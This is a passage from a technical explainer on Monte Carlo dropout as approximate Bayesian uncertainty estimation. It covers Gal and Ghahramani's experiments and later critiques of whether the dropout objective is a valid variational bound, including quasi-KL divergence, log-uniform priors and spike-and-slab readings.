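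Suppose four passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2, and $\tau = 4$. The mean is 2.1, the passes have a variance of 0.05 and the noise adds 0.25, so the predictive standard deviation is 0.55. If the measurement is 2.6, the log-likelihood is −0.73. With $\tau = 400$ and the same four outputs it would be −7.3, because 2.6 is four noise standard deviations from the closest pass. With $\tau = 0.04$ it would be −2.5, because so much noise spreads the probability over values far from all the passes. The log-likelihood therefore penalises error bars that are too wide as well as ones that are too narrow.

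The mean and variance can hide the shape of the predictive distribution. Under $q$, the spring's stretch per unit load was 0.914 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At a load of 10, about nine passes in ten give 9.1 and the rest give 0. The predictive mean is 8.2 with a standard deviation of 2.8, but no pass gives 8.2. Gal and Ghahramani expected the predictive distribution to have many peaks in general and wrote that the mean and variance "only give a glimpse into its properties". In a wide network, the effects of many masks add up, so the outputs usually look more like a bell curve.

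Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but thought that ten gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with ten passes and 7% with a hundred. The computation grows in proportion to the number of passes, $T$. A graphics processor can run $T$ copies of the input as one batch, so the result may take no longer to arrive, but the processor has less capacity for other inputs.

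The mean of the passes can also be a better prediction than the usual single pass through averaged weights, though often not by much. Gal and Ghahramani found that averaging 100 passes reduced the CIFAR-10 test error of three published convolutional networks from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32%, and from 7.95% to 7.71%. They saw no improvement on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and guessed that so much data already regularises the network enough.

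The uncertainty is not calibrated, so an error bar of a given size can mean different things in different models. Gal and Ghahramani suggested ranking a test point's standard deviation among those of other data points. A standard deviation of 5 indicates high uncertainty if most other points have values between 0.2 and 2, but fairly low uncertainty if most have values between 10 and 15.

### Entropy and mutual information

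A classifier's output in each pass is a vector of class probabilities $\hat p^{\,t}$, so there is no noise variance to add. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these vectors over the passes. The predictive entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. It measures total uncertainty. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

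$$I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_c \hat p^{\,t}_c \log \hat p^{\,t}_c\Big).$$

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a mole as malignant or benign, and three passes put the probability of malignancy at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, and its entropy (in natural logarithms) is 0.673. The three passes have entropies of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, averaging 0.536. The mutual information is the difference, 0.137, so about a fifth of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the passes.

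For a second mole, all three passes give 0.6. The predictive entropy is again 0.673, but the mutual information is zero. We would see this if six in ten moles that look like this one were malignant. Under the model, more labelled photographs would help with the first mole but not with the second. A single pass through averaged weights cannot distinguish the two cases, because it gives only one probability and so there is no disagreement between passes to measure.

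This distinction matters in active learning, where a model chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added the ten images with the highest uncertainty score in each of 100 rounds. Reaching 5% test error took 335 images when they chose by mutual information, 355 by predictive entropy, and 295 by the variation ratio, which is one minus the largest average probability. Choosing at random took 835.

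The total uncertainty worked about as well as the epistemic part alone, possibly because few MNIST digits are truly ambiguous, which leaves little aleatoric uncertainty to distort the entropy score. Random choice was clearly worse than all three scores, but the small differences between the scores may be noise because the results average only three runs.

### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first demonstrated the method on extrapolation. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and used them to predict values well beyond the last measurement. Far from the data, the network with ordinary dropout predicted 0, the mean of the centred data, with no indication that the prediction was unreliable. No model continued the seasonal cycle. The mean prediction from Monte Carlo dropout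 was also wrong, but its error bars were large.

How the error bars behaved away from the data depended on the non-linearity $\sigma$ and was not learned from the measurements. The uncertainty kept growing with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, \cdot)$, but stayed bounded with tanh units. Far from the data, each dropout mask turns a ReLU network into a straight line with its own slope, so the passes spread further apart. Tanh units saturate at −1 or 1, so each pass flattens out and the distance between passes stops growing.

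The error bars could also be too small. In Gal and Ghahramani's appendix, a network filled in missing stretches of a solar irradiance record. Its uncertainty rose in the gaps, but it was still overconfident. They attributed this to variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty unless its family of approximating distributions contains the true posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet on MNIST and gave it twelve pictures of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five pictures as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. Over 100 passes with dropout on, the probability of class 5 ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 for the middle pictures, which a single pass would not show. This network had dropout only before its last layer, so the spread reflects uncertainty about that layer's weights alone. A test on one digit is also little evidence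 of how often the method shows high uncertainty when it should.

The quantitative test used ten regression datasets, ranging in size from 308 measurements of yacht resistance to 515,345 songs whose release year the network had to predict. It compared dropout with Alex Graves's 2011 method, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and with probabilistic backpropagation, a 2015 method by Hernández-Lobato and Adams that also keeps a Gaussian for each weight but updates it differently. The table shows root mean squared error (RMSE, lower is better) and log-likelihood (higher is better) for four of the datasets.

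| Dataset | RMSE: variational | RMSE: prob. backprop. | RMSE: dropout | Log-lik.: variational | Log-lik.: prob. backprop. | Log-lik.: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete Strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein Structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

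Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Gal and Ghahramani also reported significantly better RMSE on every dataset except Yacht, but this overstates the result. On Boston Housing, dropout's RMSE was 0.04 lower than that of probabilistic backpropagation, with a standard error of 0.19, and on two other datasets the methods tied to two decimals. Gal and Ghahramani had limited training to match the running time of probabilistic backpropagation. With ten times as many passes through the data, dropout's RMSE on Yacht fell to 0.72, which beat probabilistic backpropagation, although the running times no longer matched.

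The settings affect how this comparison can be interpreted. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the dropout rates were 0.05 and 0.005. At the lower rate, 78% of passes drop no hidden units. The prior length-scale was 0.01 for most datasets, which means a prior standard deviation of 100 for each weight and almost no weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani chose $\tau$ to maximise the log-likelihood on validation data, using Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to pick the next value to try.

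Tuning $\tau$ this way fits the constant part of the error bar to held-out errors, which would help any network, Bayesian or not. When Gal and Ghahramani set the dropout rate to zero on Boston Housing, the log-likelihood was −2.59, close to the −2.57 of probabilistic backpropagation and far above the −2.90 of variational inference. Dropout raised it by 0.13, about twice the standard error. Dropout was therefore a good practical choice, but most of its lead over variational inference did not come from disagreement between passes. The experiment also did not compare $q$ with the true posterior, as later tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did.

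In the last experiment, Gal and Ghahramani used the uncertainty to make decisions. A simulated agent with nine "eyes" moved around a flat world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. A network estimated the value of each of five actions. The usual strategy, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one otherwise. They instead used Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the action with the highest estimated value under those weights. With dropout, this takes a single forward pass with units dropped at random.

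After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches, while epsilon-greedy needed 175. Some of this gap probably comes from the epsilon-greedy schedule, which started with only random moves and reduced them over 200,000 steps. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still choosing actions at random, when epsilon-greedy had largely stopped exploring. Under exact Thompson sampling, the randomness would fade as the posterior narrowed, but here the dropout rate was fixed at 0.1. Later methods learn the rate from the data.

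### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At step $t$ it combines the current item with its previous hidden state,

$$h_t = \sigma(x_t W + h_{t-1} U + b),$$

with the same matrices $W$ and $U$ at every step. Around 2015 people applied dropout only to the inputs and outputs of such networks, with a new mask at each step. On the recurrent connections, the repeated noise seemed to drown the signal.

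The Bayesian reading treats $W$ and $U$ each as a single unknown, so one draw from $q$ fixes both for the whole sequence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore used the same mask at every time step, including on the recurrent connections, unlike in their convolutional version. Sharing the mask also explains why the noise does less harm. With a dropout rate of 0.25 and a fresh mask at each step, a value carried by one unit has a 0.3% chance of surviving 20 steps. With a shared mask, the unit has a 75% chance of being kept for the whole sequence and is otherwise dropped for all of it.

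For text, they also dropped rows of the embedding matrix, in which each row is the vector for one word in the vocabulary. The same mask applies throughout a passage, so dropping "the" removes every "the" in it.

They tested this on the Penn Treebank, a text collection of about 890,000 words, using a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers). They measured perplexity, where a score of 73 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 73 equally likely ones. The best previous single model had reached 78.4 with ordinary dropout. The new version reached 75.2 with one pass through averaged weights and 73.4 with the average of 1,000 random passes. They had also tuned the weight decay, which the earlier model did not use, so the masks may not account for all of the gain. They measured only accuracy and left the quality of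 the uncertainty estimates to future work.

The shared mask became popular as a regulariser under the name "variational dropout", which confusingly also refers to the Gaussian-noise method with the log-uniform prior. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) used the shared mask for inputs and outputs but dropped individual weights in the recurrent connections. The Bayesian argument may not have been essential to the shared mask's success. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) noted that the theory for separate masks is very similar and that shared and separate masks perform about equally well in LSTMs.

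### Dropping whole blocks of layers

The same procedure of leaving the randomness on at prediction time and averaging can at least be carried out with other kinds of random regularisation. A current example is stochastic depth. Many vision networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F_l$ to its input, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. During training, stochastic depth randomly skips the correction for an entire block, so the data pass through unchanged.

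*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) compared this with Monte Carlo dropout on three object detectors. The researchers fine-tuned trained networks with the random layers active, then made up to 20 passes per image. The table shows each method's best configuration on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Accuracy is mean average precision. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy, so lower is better. The ranking score is the average accuracy of the remaining detections as the most uncertain ones are discarded, so higher is better.

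| Detector | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

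Stochastic depth ranked detections better but was slightly less accurate on all three detectors. Its calibration was better on two and worse on Faster R-CNN. Both methods had the same settings on RT-DETRx, so the kind of randomness probably explains the differences there. The cause is harder to identify on the other two detectors, because the configurations also differ in drop rate, in which layers are random and in the confidence threshold below which the detector discards a detection. Müller and colleagues found that this threshold had the largest effect on the balance between accuracy and ranking.

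Accuracy fell steeply with both dropout and stochastic depth on images unlike the training photographs, such as sketches, cartoons and tattoos. Predictive entropy rose only a little in YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, but in Faster R-CNN it roughly doubled on tattoos. So the choice of detector affected whether the uncertainty gave a useful warning more than the choice between dropout and stochastic depth did.

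The Bayesian justification is looser here than for dropout. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence between their discrete $q$ and a Gaussian prior is ill-posed, and they use weight decay in its place.

### Where people use it now

Müller and colleagues describe the reuse of random regularisers for uncertainty as widespread, and recent work often treats Monte Carlo dropout as the baseline. In active learning, *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (2025) adapts the mutual-information idea to regression, where there are no class probabilities. It scores an input by how far each pass's prediction lies from the average prediction, and its test data include superconductor measurements and diamond prices. The 2026 spatial model that followed the weight decay formula layer by layer is another recent application.

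*BALD-SAM* (2026) is about interactive segmentation, where a user clicks on points to help a model outline an object. It again uses mutual information to find the point where a click would be most informative. Its main method samples the last layer from a Gaussian fitted at the trained weights, much as MacKay did, and is compared with Monte Carlo dropout. One version of the comparison adds dropout only after training. The derivation does not cover this version, because $q$ comes from optimising the weights with dropout on. Another version uses dropout during training.

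These recent uses are in vision, spatial statistics and regression on tabular data, so they don't show how widely people apply the method to large language models. The same condition on training would limit its use there, because developers often pretrain such models with little or no dropout, and switching it on afterwards does not sample from an approximate posterior. If they use dropout while fine-tuning a small set of added weights, the derivation could apply to those weights, but the passes would not measure uncertainty about the rest of the model. Computation is also a concern, since with 20 passes per token, a 500-token answer takes 10,000 passes instead of 500.

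## Whether the dropout objective is a valid variational bound

As the width $s$ of the added noise shrinks to zero, $q$ becomes ordinary dropout, but a constant in the KL divergence goes to infinity. This constant doesn't affect the fitted weights, but it makes the evidence lower bound minus infinity for every $q$. Calling a dropout network an approximation to the posterior therefore needs further argument.

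### Point masses under a Gaussian prior

Without the added noise, $q$ for the spring puts probability 0.9 on exactly 0.914 and 0.1 on exactly 0. The Gaussian prior is continuous, so it gives each of these numbers probability zero. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio with the prior in its denominator, so here it divides by zero and is infinite. In general, it can be finite only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under the prior. A $q$ that puts all its probability on such a set, as this one does, is singular with respect to the prior.

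The posterior is also continuous, so the divergence from $q$ to the posterior has the same problem for every value of $m$. Hron and colleagues therefore describe standard variational inference with this $q$ as impossible. An ordinary trained network has the same problem, because a single fitted weight vector is also a point mass.

Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged in their appendix that the KL divergence "blows-up". They suggested setting $s$ to the smallest relative step a computer can represent, about $10^{-33}$ in quadruple precision, which makes the logarithm of $s$ a finite −76. This gives a valid but very loose bound. For the spring, the log evidence is −2.56 and the bound is −77.1. Each further weight would lower the bound by roughly another 76.

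### Two repairs and their common limit

In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, Gal proposed a second repair, making the prior discrete. If the weights can only take values on a grid with spacing $\Delta$, each grid point has a positive prior probability, roughly the Gaussian density times $\Delta^K$ for a row of $K$ weights. The KL divergence is then finite as long as $q$ is also restricted to the grid.

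Gal expected both repairs to give the same fitted weights, but on a grid $m$ can only take discrete values, so the objective has no gradient. To get around this, Gal used a "continuous relaxation" of the discrete problem. Hron and colleagues objected that the thesis did not specify the relaxation, and that defining it as whichever one produces the dropout penalty would be circular.

They then proved that the two repairs have the same limit. As the noise shrinks or the grid gets finer, the KL divergence grows without bound, but the growing part does not depend on where $q$ puts its points. What remains after subtracting it is the quasi-KL divergence,

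$$\mathrm{QKL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{\pi(w)}\right],$$

where $q(w)$ is the probability of a point and $\pi(w)$ is the prior density there. (The prior density is $\pi$ here because $p$ is the keep probability.) The theorem assumes points with rational coordinates, which excludes nothing in practice, since every number a computer stores is rational.

For one row of $K$ weights, $q$ has two points, so the average has two terms:

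$$\mathrm{QKL} = p \log\frac{p}{\pi(m)} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{\pi(0)} .$$

The Gaussian prior has $-\log \pi(w) = \frac{l^2}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{K}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{l^2}$, where the $\pi$ inside the last logarithm is the number 3.14. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{QKL} = -h(p) + \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2 + \frac{K}{2}\log\frac{2\pi}{l^2} .$$

The first term is minus the entropy of the mask, the second is the dropout penalty, and the third does not depend on $m$. To recover the full KL divergence, one adds $-\frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e s^2)$ for noise of width $s$, or $-K\log\Delta$ for the grid. These added terms go to infinity as $s$ and $\Delta$ go to zero.

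So the dropout loss does follow from a well-defined quantity, but Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising this quantity gives a good approximation to the posterior. They worked out one encouraging case, in which the target is a Gaussian in many dimensions and $q$ is a Gaussian confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. The best $q$ then lies along the directions in which the target varies most, as in principal component analysis. This case is favourable because $q$ can match the target's shape exactly within any subspace.

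Setting $p = 1$ turns dropout off and reduces the formula to $\frac{l^2}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$ plus a constant, which is ordinary weight decay. Training without dropout therefore also minimises a quasi-KL divergence, even though its $q$ has no spread, so the quasi-KL argument cannot show that dropout's spread is right.

### An objective that can exceed the evidence

A true KL divergence is never negative, which is why the evidence lower bound stays below the log evidence. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative. When it replaces the KL term, the objective can rise as high as the logarithm of

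$$\sum_{w \in S} p(D \mid w)\,\pi(w),$$

where $S$ is the set of points that $q$ uses. The evidence is an integral of the same product over all weights, and there is no reason for the sum to be smaller. For the spring, the quasi objective is −2.51, slightly above the log evidence of −2.56. Without dropout it is −1.95.

The objective's value also depends on the units. If we measure the loads in units ten times smaller, the loads become 10 and 20, the fitted weight becomes 0.0914, and $l = 10$ expresses the same prior belief as before. The evidence does not change, but the prior density at each point is ten times higher, so the objective rises by $\log 10 = 2.3$ to −0.20. With a proper KL divergence, the densities of the prior and the approximate posterior would both rescale, and the change would cancel.

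The shifts do not depend on $m$, so they do not affect fitting $m$, but they matter when someone uses the objective to choose the prior. People choose priors using the evidence, or tight lower bounds on it, because a higher value indicates a prior that suits the data better. The table shows the results for the spring with two length-scales. The second is absurd because it forces the stretch per unit load to within about $10^{-33}$ of zero.

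| Quantity, with the best $m$ for each prior | $l = 1$ | $l = 10^{33}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log evidence | −2.56 | −9.81 |
| Lower bound with noise $s = 10^{-33}$ | −77.1 | −9.81 |
| Objective with the quasi-KL divergence | −2.51 | 65.6 |

The evidence favours the sensible prior, while the lower bound and the quasi objective favour the absurd one. The lower bound is valid under both priors, but it is tight only when the prior is as narrow as the noise. The quasi objective has no upper limit because $K \log l$ grows indefinitely with $l$, while the loss from predicting zero stays finite. Hron and colleagues suggested that a bias of this kind might explain why people had to tune the prior's hyperparameters on validation data.

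In a related test of the dropout rate, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on a small regression problem and compared the lower bound with the log-likelihood on test data. The bound was around −21,700 per training point, against test log-likelihoods between −2.6 and −0.4, so nearly all of it was presumably the noise constant. That constant is the same for every dropout rate, so differences in the bound between rates could still be informative. With $\tau$ set to 20 or 50, rates with a higher bound also did better on test data. But with $\tau = 10$, a rate of 0.5 had a higher bound than no dropout and a worse test log-likelihood.

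One of Gal's explanations was that the mask entropy $h(p)$, which is largest at a rate of 0.5, outweighs the data term when the network is large for its dataset. Training on far more data did restore the correlation. He also suggested that the dropout rate might be part of the model instead of $q$, in which case changing it changes the evidence itself.

### Gaussian dropout and the log-uniform prior

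Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit by a draw from $N(1, \alpha)$ instead of by 0 or 1. Setting $\alpha = (1-p)/p$ gives the noise the same relative variance as ordinary dropout, so $p = 0.9$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.11$. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling used $q(w) = N(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$ for each weight, where $\theta$ is the fitted value. This $q$ has a density, so it avoids the singularity, but the prior causes another problem.

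Kingma and his co-authors showed that only the log-uniform prior, $\pi(w) = C/|w|$, under which every order of magnitude is equally likely, keeps the KL divergence independent of $\theta$, as training without weight decay requires. To see that it works, write $w = \theta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The entropy of $w$ is the entropy $H$ of $\varepsilon$ plus $\log|\theta|$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = -\big(H(\varepsilon) + \log|\theta|\big) + \big(\log|\theta| + \mathbb{E}\log|\varepsilon|\big) - \log C ,$$

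and $\log|\theta|$ cancels. The prior also had an appealing interpretation. Numbers in a computer's floating-point format roughly follow a log-uniform distribution over a finite range, so the KL term limits how many significant digits $q$ stores for each weight.

But $1/|w|$ has infinite total mass, both near zero and in the tails, so no constant $C$ makes it a probability distribution. Some priors with this defect still give a proper posterior once there are data. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, showed that this one generally does not. The proof is short. Let $L(w)$ be the likelihood as a function of one weight, and suppose it is continuous and positive at zero. Then there are positive numbers $r$ and $\delta$ with $L(w) > r$ whenever $|w| < \delta$, and

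$$\int \frac{C}{|w|}\,L(w)\,dw \;\geq\; 2rC\int_0^{\delta}\frac{dw}{w} = \infty .$$

Networks with the usual non-linearities and likelihoods meet the condition, because setting one weight to zero makes the data less likely but not impossible. For the spring, the likelihood at $w = 0$ is about 10,000 times lower than at its peak, but the integral still diverges. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then infinite, so there is no posterior for $q$ to approximate.

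An obvious fix is to cut the prior off at a smallest and a largest magnitude. It would work if the posterior settled down as the range widened, but Hron and colleagues found that it does not. Their example is a logistic regression with one weight, where the probability of the label 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-wx})$, and a single observation with $x = 1$ and label 1. If the prior is uniform in $\log|w|$ between $a$ and $b$, the posterior mean is approximately

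$$\frac{e^{b} - 2\log 2}{b - a} .$$

Depending on how $a$ and $b$ grow, the posterior mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity. Kingma and his co-authors gave the approximate range of magnitudes as $2^{-8}$ to $2^8$ for single precision and $2^{-11}$ to $2^{11}$ for double precision. The posterior mean is 23 with the first range and 134 with the second, so switching from single to double precision would increase it almost sixfold.

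The size of the problem varies between weights. For the spring, the region near zero would hold more posterior mass than the peak only if the lower cut-off were below about $10^{-1300}$, so a truncated prior would do little harm. But in a large network, setting a single weight to zero may hardly change the likelihood, and then the cut-off largely determines that weight's posterior.

Yet the method trained good networks. Hron and colleagues explained this by interpreting the objective as penalised maximum likelihood instead of variational inference. Up to an infinite constant, the KL term depends only on the ratio $\theta^2/\sigma^2$ of a weight's squared mean to its variance, and it increases with this ratio. Training therefore maximises the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty on weights that are large relative to their noise. This objective is well behaved even though the posterior does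 not exist.

On this reading, nothing fixes the strength of the penalty, and the noise in $q$ does not have its usual interpretation as uncertainty. Kingma and colleagues had already found that dividing the KL term by three helped in the networks they tested, which is ordinary tuning for a penalised likelihood but hard to justify as Bayesian inference. Later researchers found that learning a separate $\alpha$ for each weight gives sparse networks, but Hron and colleagues argued that this sparsity does not result from Bayesian inference either.

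A second version of Gaussian dropout shares one noise value across each row of weights, as ordinary dropout does. The row then always lies on the line through zero and $\theta$, so the singularity returns. Treating only the shared noise as random gives a valid bound, but training then fits every weight by maximum likelihood without regularisation.

### Proper priors for Gaussian dropout

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, replaced the log-uniform prior with one in two levels. Each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and its own variance $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ is uniform between two limits. For a given $\gamma$, the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior is

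$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\alpha\theta^2} + \frac{(1+\alpha)\theta^2}{2\gamma} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

The KL divergence is smallest when the prior variance is $\gamma = (1+\alpha)\theta^2$, where it equals $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/\alpha)$. This does not depend on $\theta$, so the fitted weights for a fixed $\alpha$ are those of Gaussian dropout, as Kingma and his co-authors wanted. The prior is also proper, so the true posterior exists.

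This answers the objection about the missing posterior but not the one about singularity. Choosing the best $\gamma$ amounts to using a point mass for it, and its prior is continuous, so the KL divergence for $\gamma$ is infinite. Liu and colleagues instead give the quasi-KL value, which is the logarithm of the width of the uniform prior's range. They conclude that users need not choose the range, but this holds only because of the point mass. If we averaged over $\gamma$ instead, the range's upper limit would set the width of the prior on the weight, and the exact posterior would depend on that limit.

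### Ten weights and 1,024 point masses

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al. (2021) tested ordinary dropout on a problem whose posterior they could compute exactly. Their model was a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps spaced along a line. They drew the ten true weights from a standard Gaussian, generated data with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and gave every method the correct noise level. The exact posterior is then a ten-dimensional Gaussian.

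Dropout gave each of the ten weights its own mask, so $q$ had $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ point masses, none of them at the true weights. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to $q$ was infinite, while for Gaussian approximations it ranged from 0.84 to 4.25. They concluded that Monte Carlo dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian".

The infinite value is weaker evidence than it looks. A finite set of points has zero chance of containing the ten real-valued true weights exactly, so the outcome was certain before the experiment. A thousand samples from the exact posterior would also get an infinite score if we treated them as point masses, and so would a deep ensemble. The test compares the posterior to $q$, the reverse of the direction that variational inference minimises, but for dropout the divergence is infinite in both directions.

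The positions of the points are the more serious problem. Ten fitted numbers determine all 1,024 positions, because every point is the fitted vector with some entries set to zero. Suppose a model has two weights, the data fix their sum at 1 but don't constrain their difference, and the fitted values are 0.5 and 0.5. With $p = 0.9$, dropout uses the points (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). Only the first has the right sum. Under $q$, the sum and the difference both have variance 0.045, although the data determine only the sum. More data about the sum would not change this.

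Le Folgoc and colleagues also point out that $q$ has several peaks even when the posterior has one. The peaks come from the masks, so they are not evidence that the data support several different explanations.

### Noise as part of the model

All of these difficulties come from treating the masks as part of $q$. Maeda instead made them part of the model, which Le Folgoc and colleagues describe as adding a prior that encourages sparse weights. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2018) develops this approach for dropout and other kinds of noise.

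Suppose a weight is the product of a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and an independent random scale $\xi$. Statisticians call the distribution of the product a Gaussian scale mixture. If $\xi$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the weight has the prior

$$\pi(w) = p\,N(0, \sigma_0^2) + (1-p)\,\delta_0 ,$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero. This is the spike-and-slab prior, which statisticians had long used to select variables in regression. Dropout gives all the weights leaving a unit the same $\xi$, so the prior switches whole units on and off. Other noise distributions give other priors. For example, Rayleigh noise gives the Laplace prior that Williams had proposed in 1994. The argument holds for any non-linearity, because it only moves the noise from the units to the weights, and it involves no approximation.

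In this model, the natural objective for a point estimate $M$ of the Gaussian part averages the likelihood over the masks and then takes the logarithm. Dropout takes the logarithm first. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[p(D \mid M, \xi)\big] - \frac{\lVert M\rVert^2}{2\sigma_0^2} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\log p(D \mid M, \xi)\big] - \frac{\lVert M\rVert^2}{2\sigma_0^2} .$$

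The right side is the dropout objective with weight decay. It is a valid bound with no infinite constants, but it bounds the log posterior density at $M$ (up to a constant), so maximising it gives a point estimate of the weights, much like ordinary weight decay.

The bound can be loose. For the spring at $M = 0.914$, the log of the average likelihood is −0.72, while the average log-likelihood is −1.54, mostly because the log-likelihood is very low when the mask is 0. Nalisnick and colleagues tightened the bound by averaging the likelihood over several masks before taking the logarithm. This improved the test log-likelihood on six of seven small regression datasets, for example from −1.72 to −1.34 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings. They took the baseline numbers from Gal and Ghahramani instead of retraining those networks, so part of the gain may have other causes.

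This reading cannot justify the error bars, because it leaves the masks at their prior, as Maeda's did with a fixed dropout rate. For the spring at a weight of 0.914, the two measurements cut the probability that the mask is 0 from one in ten to about one in 90,000, but Monte Carlo dropout still draws a 0 one time in ten. Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015) noticed this conflict earlier, in *Bayesian Dropout*. They argued that exact inference over the masks would find the best units to drop for each observation, which would let the remaining weights co-adapt again. To reproduce dropout, they had to add an explicit constraint that the data do not inform the masks.

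Nalisnick and colleagues present the fixed masks as an advantage, since a prior is not supposed to change as data arrive. This answers the complaint that dropout's $q$ fails to narrow with more data, but it gives up the claim that the random passes come from a posterior. The fitted weights are the same on either reading, so a user who wants only a regulariser can ignore the dispute. Anyone who wants error bars needs evidence that the spread of the passes follows the true posterior, which neither derivation provides.

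The two readings can be combined into a valid bound. Under a spike-and-slab prior, the point mass of $q$ at zero is no longer singular, because the prior has a point mass there too. The point mass at $m$ is still a problem, but it can be replaced with a Gaussian of positive width. If $q$ and the prior have the same keep probability $p$, the KL divergence is then $p$ times the divergence between two ordinary Gaussians, which is finite and easy to compute. Training would have to learn the widths as well as the means, whereas dropout learns only the means.

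## Whether dropout uncertainty behaves like posterior uncertainty

The 2026 tutorial by Valdenegro-Toro still describes each dropout pass as a sample from an approximate posterior. Researchers cannot check this against the exact posterior of a large network, so they have looked for behaviour that any good approximation should share with it. Uncertainty about the function should shrink as data accumulate, and it should usually grow where there are no data. People who use the error bars also want them to match the actual errors, but that is a separate question because even an exact posterior can be badly calibrated under a bad prior.

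### More data

A model with one weight is enough to show the first problem. Let $f = wx$ with $x = 1$ at every data point, and let every measured target be exactly 2. The modeller doesn't know that the targets are noiseless and assumes $\tau = 1$, along with $l = 1$ and $p = 0.9$. With $N$ data points, dropout training minimises

$$\frac{N}{2}\big[(2 - pm)^2 + p(1-p)m^2\big] + \frac{p}{2}m^2 ,$$

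and the minimum is at $m = 2N/(N+1)$, whatever $p$ is. This is also the exact posterior mean. But each pass outputs $m$ with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the passes have a standard deviation of $0.3m$, which is 0.55 at $N = 10$ and 0.60 at $N = 1{,}000$. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, or 0.30 and 0.03. With a hundred times more data, the correct error bar shrinks about tenfold, while dropout's gets slightly wider, because weight decay matters less and $m$ moves up towards 2.

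The average of the passes is also wrong, tending to 1.8 instead of 2 as the amount of data grows. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) proves a general result for dropout on the inputs. However much data there is, masking multiplies the average effect of a product of $k$ inputs by $p^k$, so at $p = 0.5$ the effect of a single input keeps half its size and that of a product of two keeps a quarter.

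Now suppose the dataset contains the same input $K$ times over, and each copy has its own weight and its own mask. With unlimited data, every weight converges to

$$m = \frac{2}{pK + 1 - p} ,$$

and the passes have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Kp(1-p)}\,m$. This is 0.60 for one input and 0.067 for a hundred. Copying a column of a dataset adds no information, but it makes the dropout error bar nine times narrower, whereas collecting more data does nothing to it.

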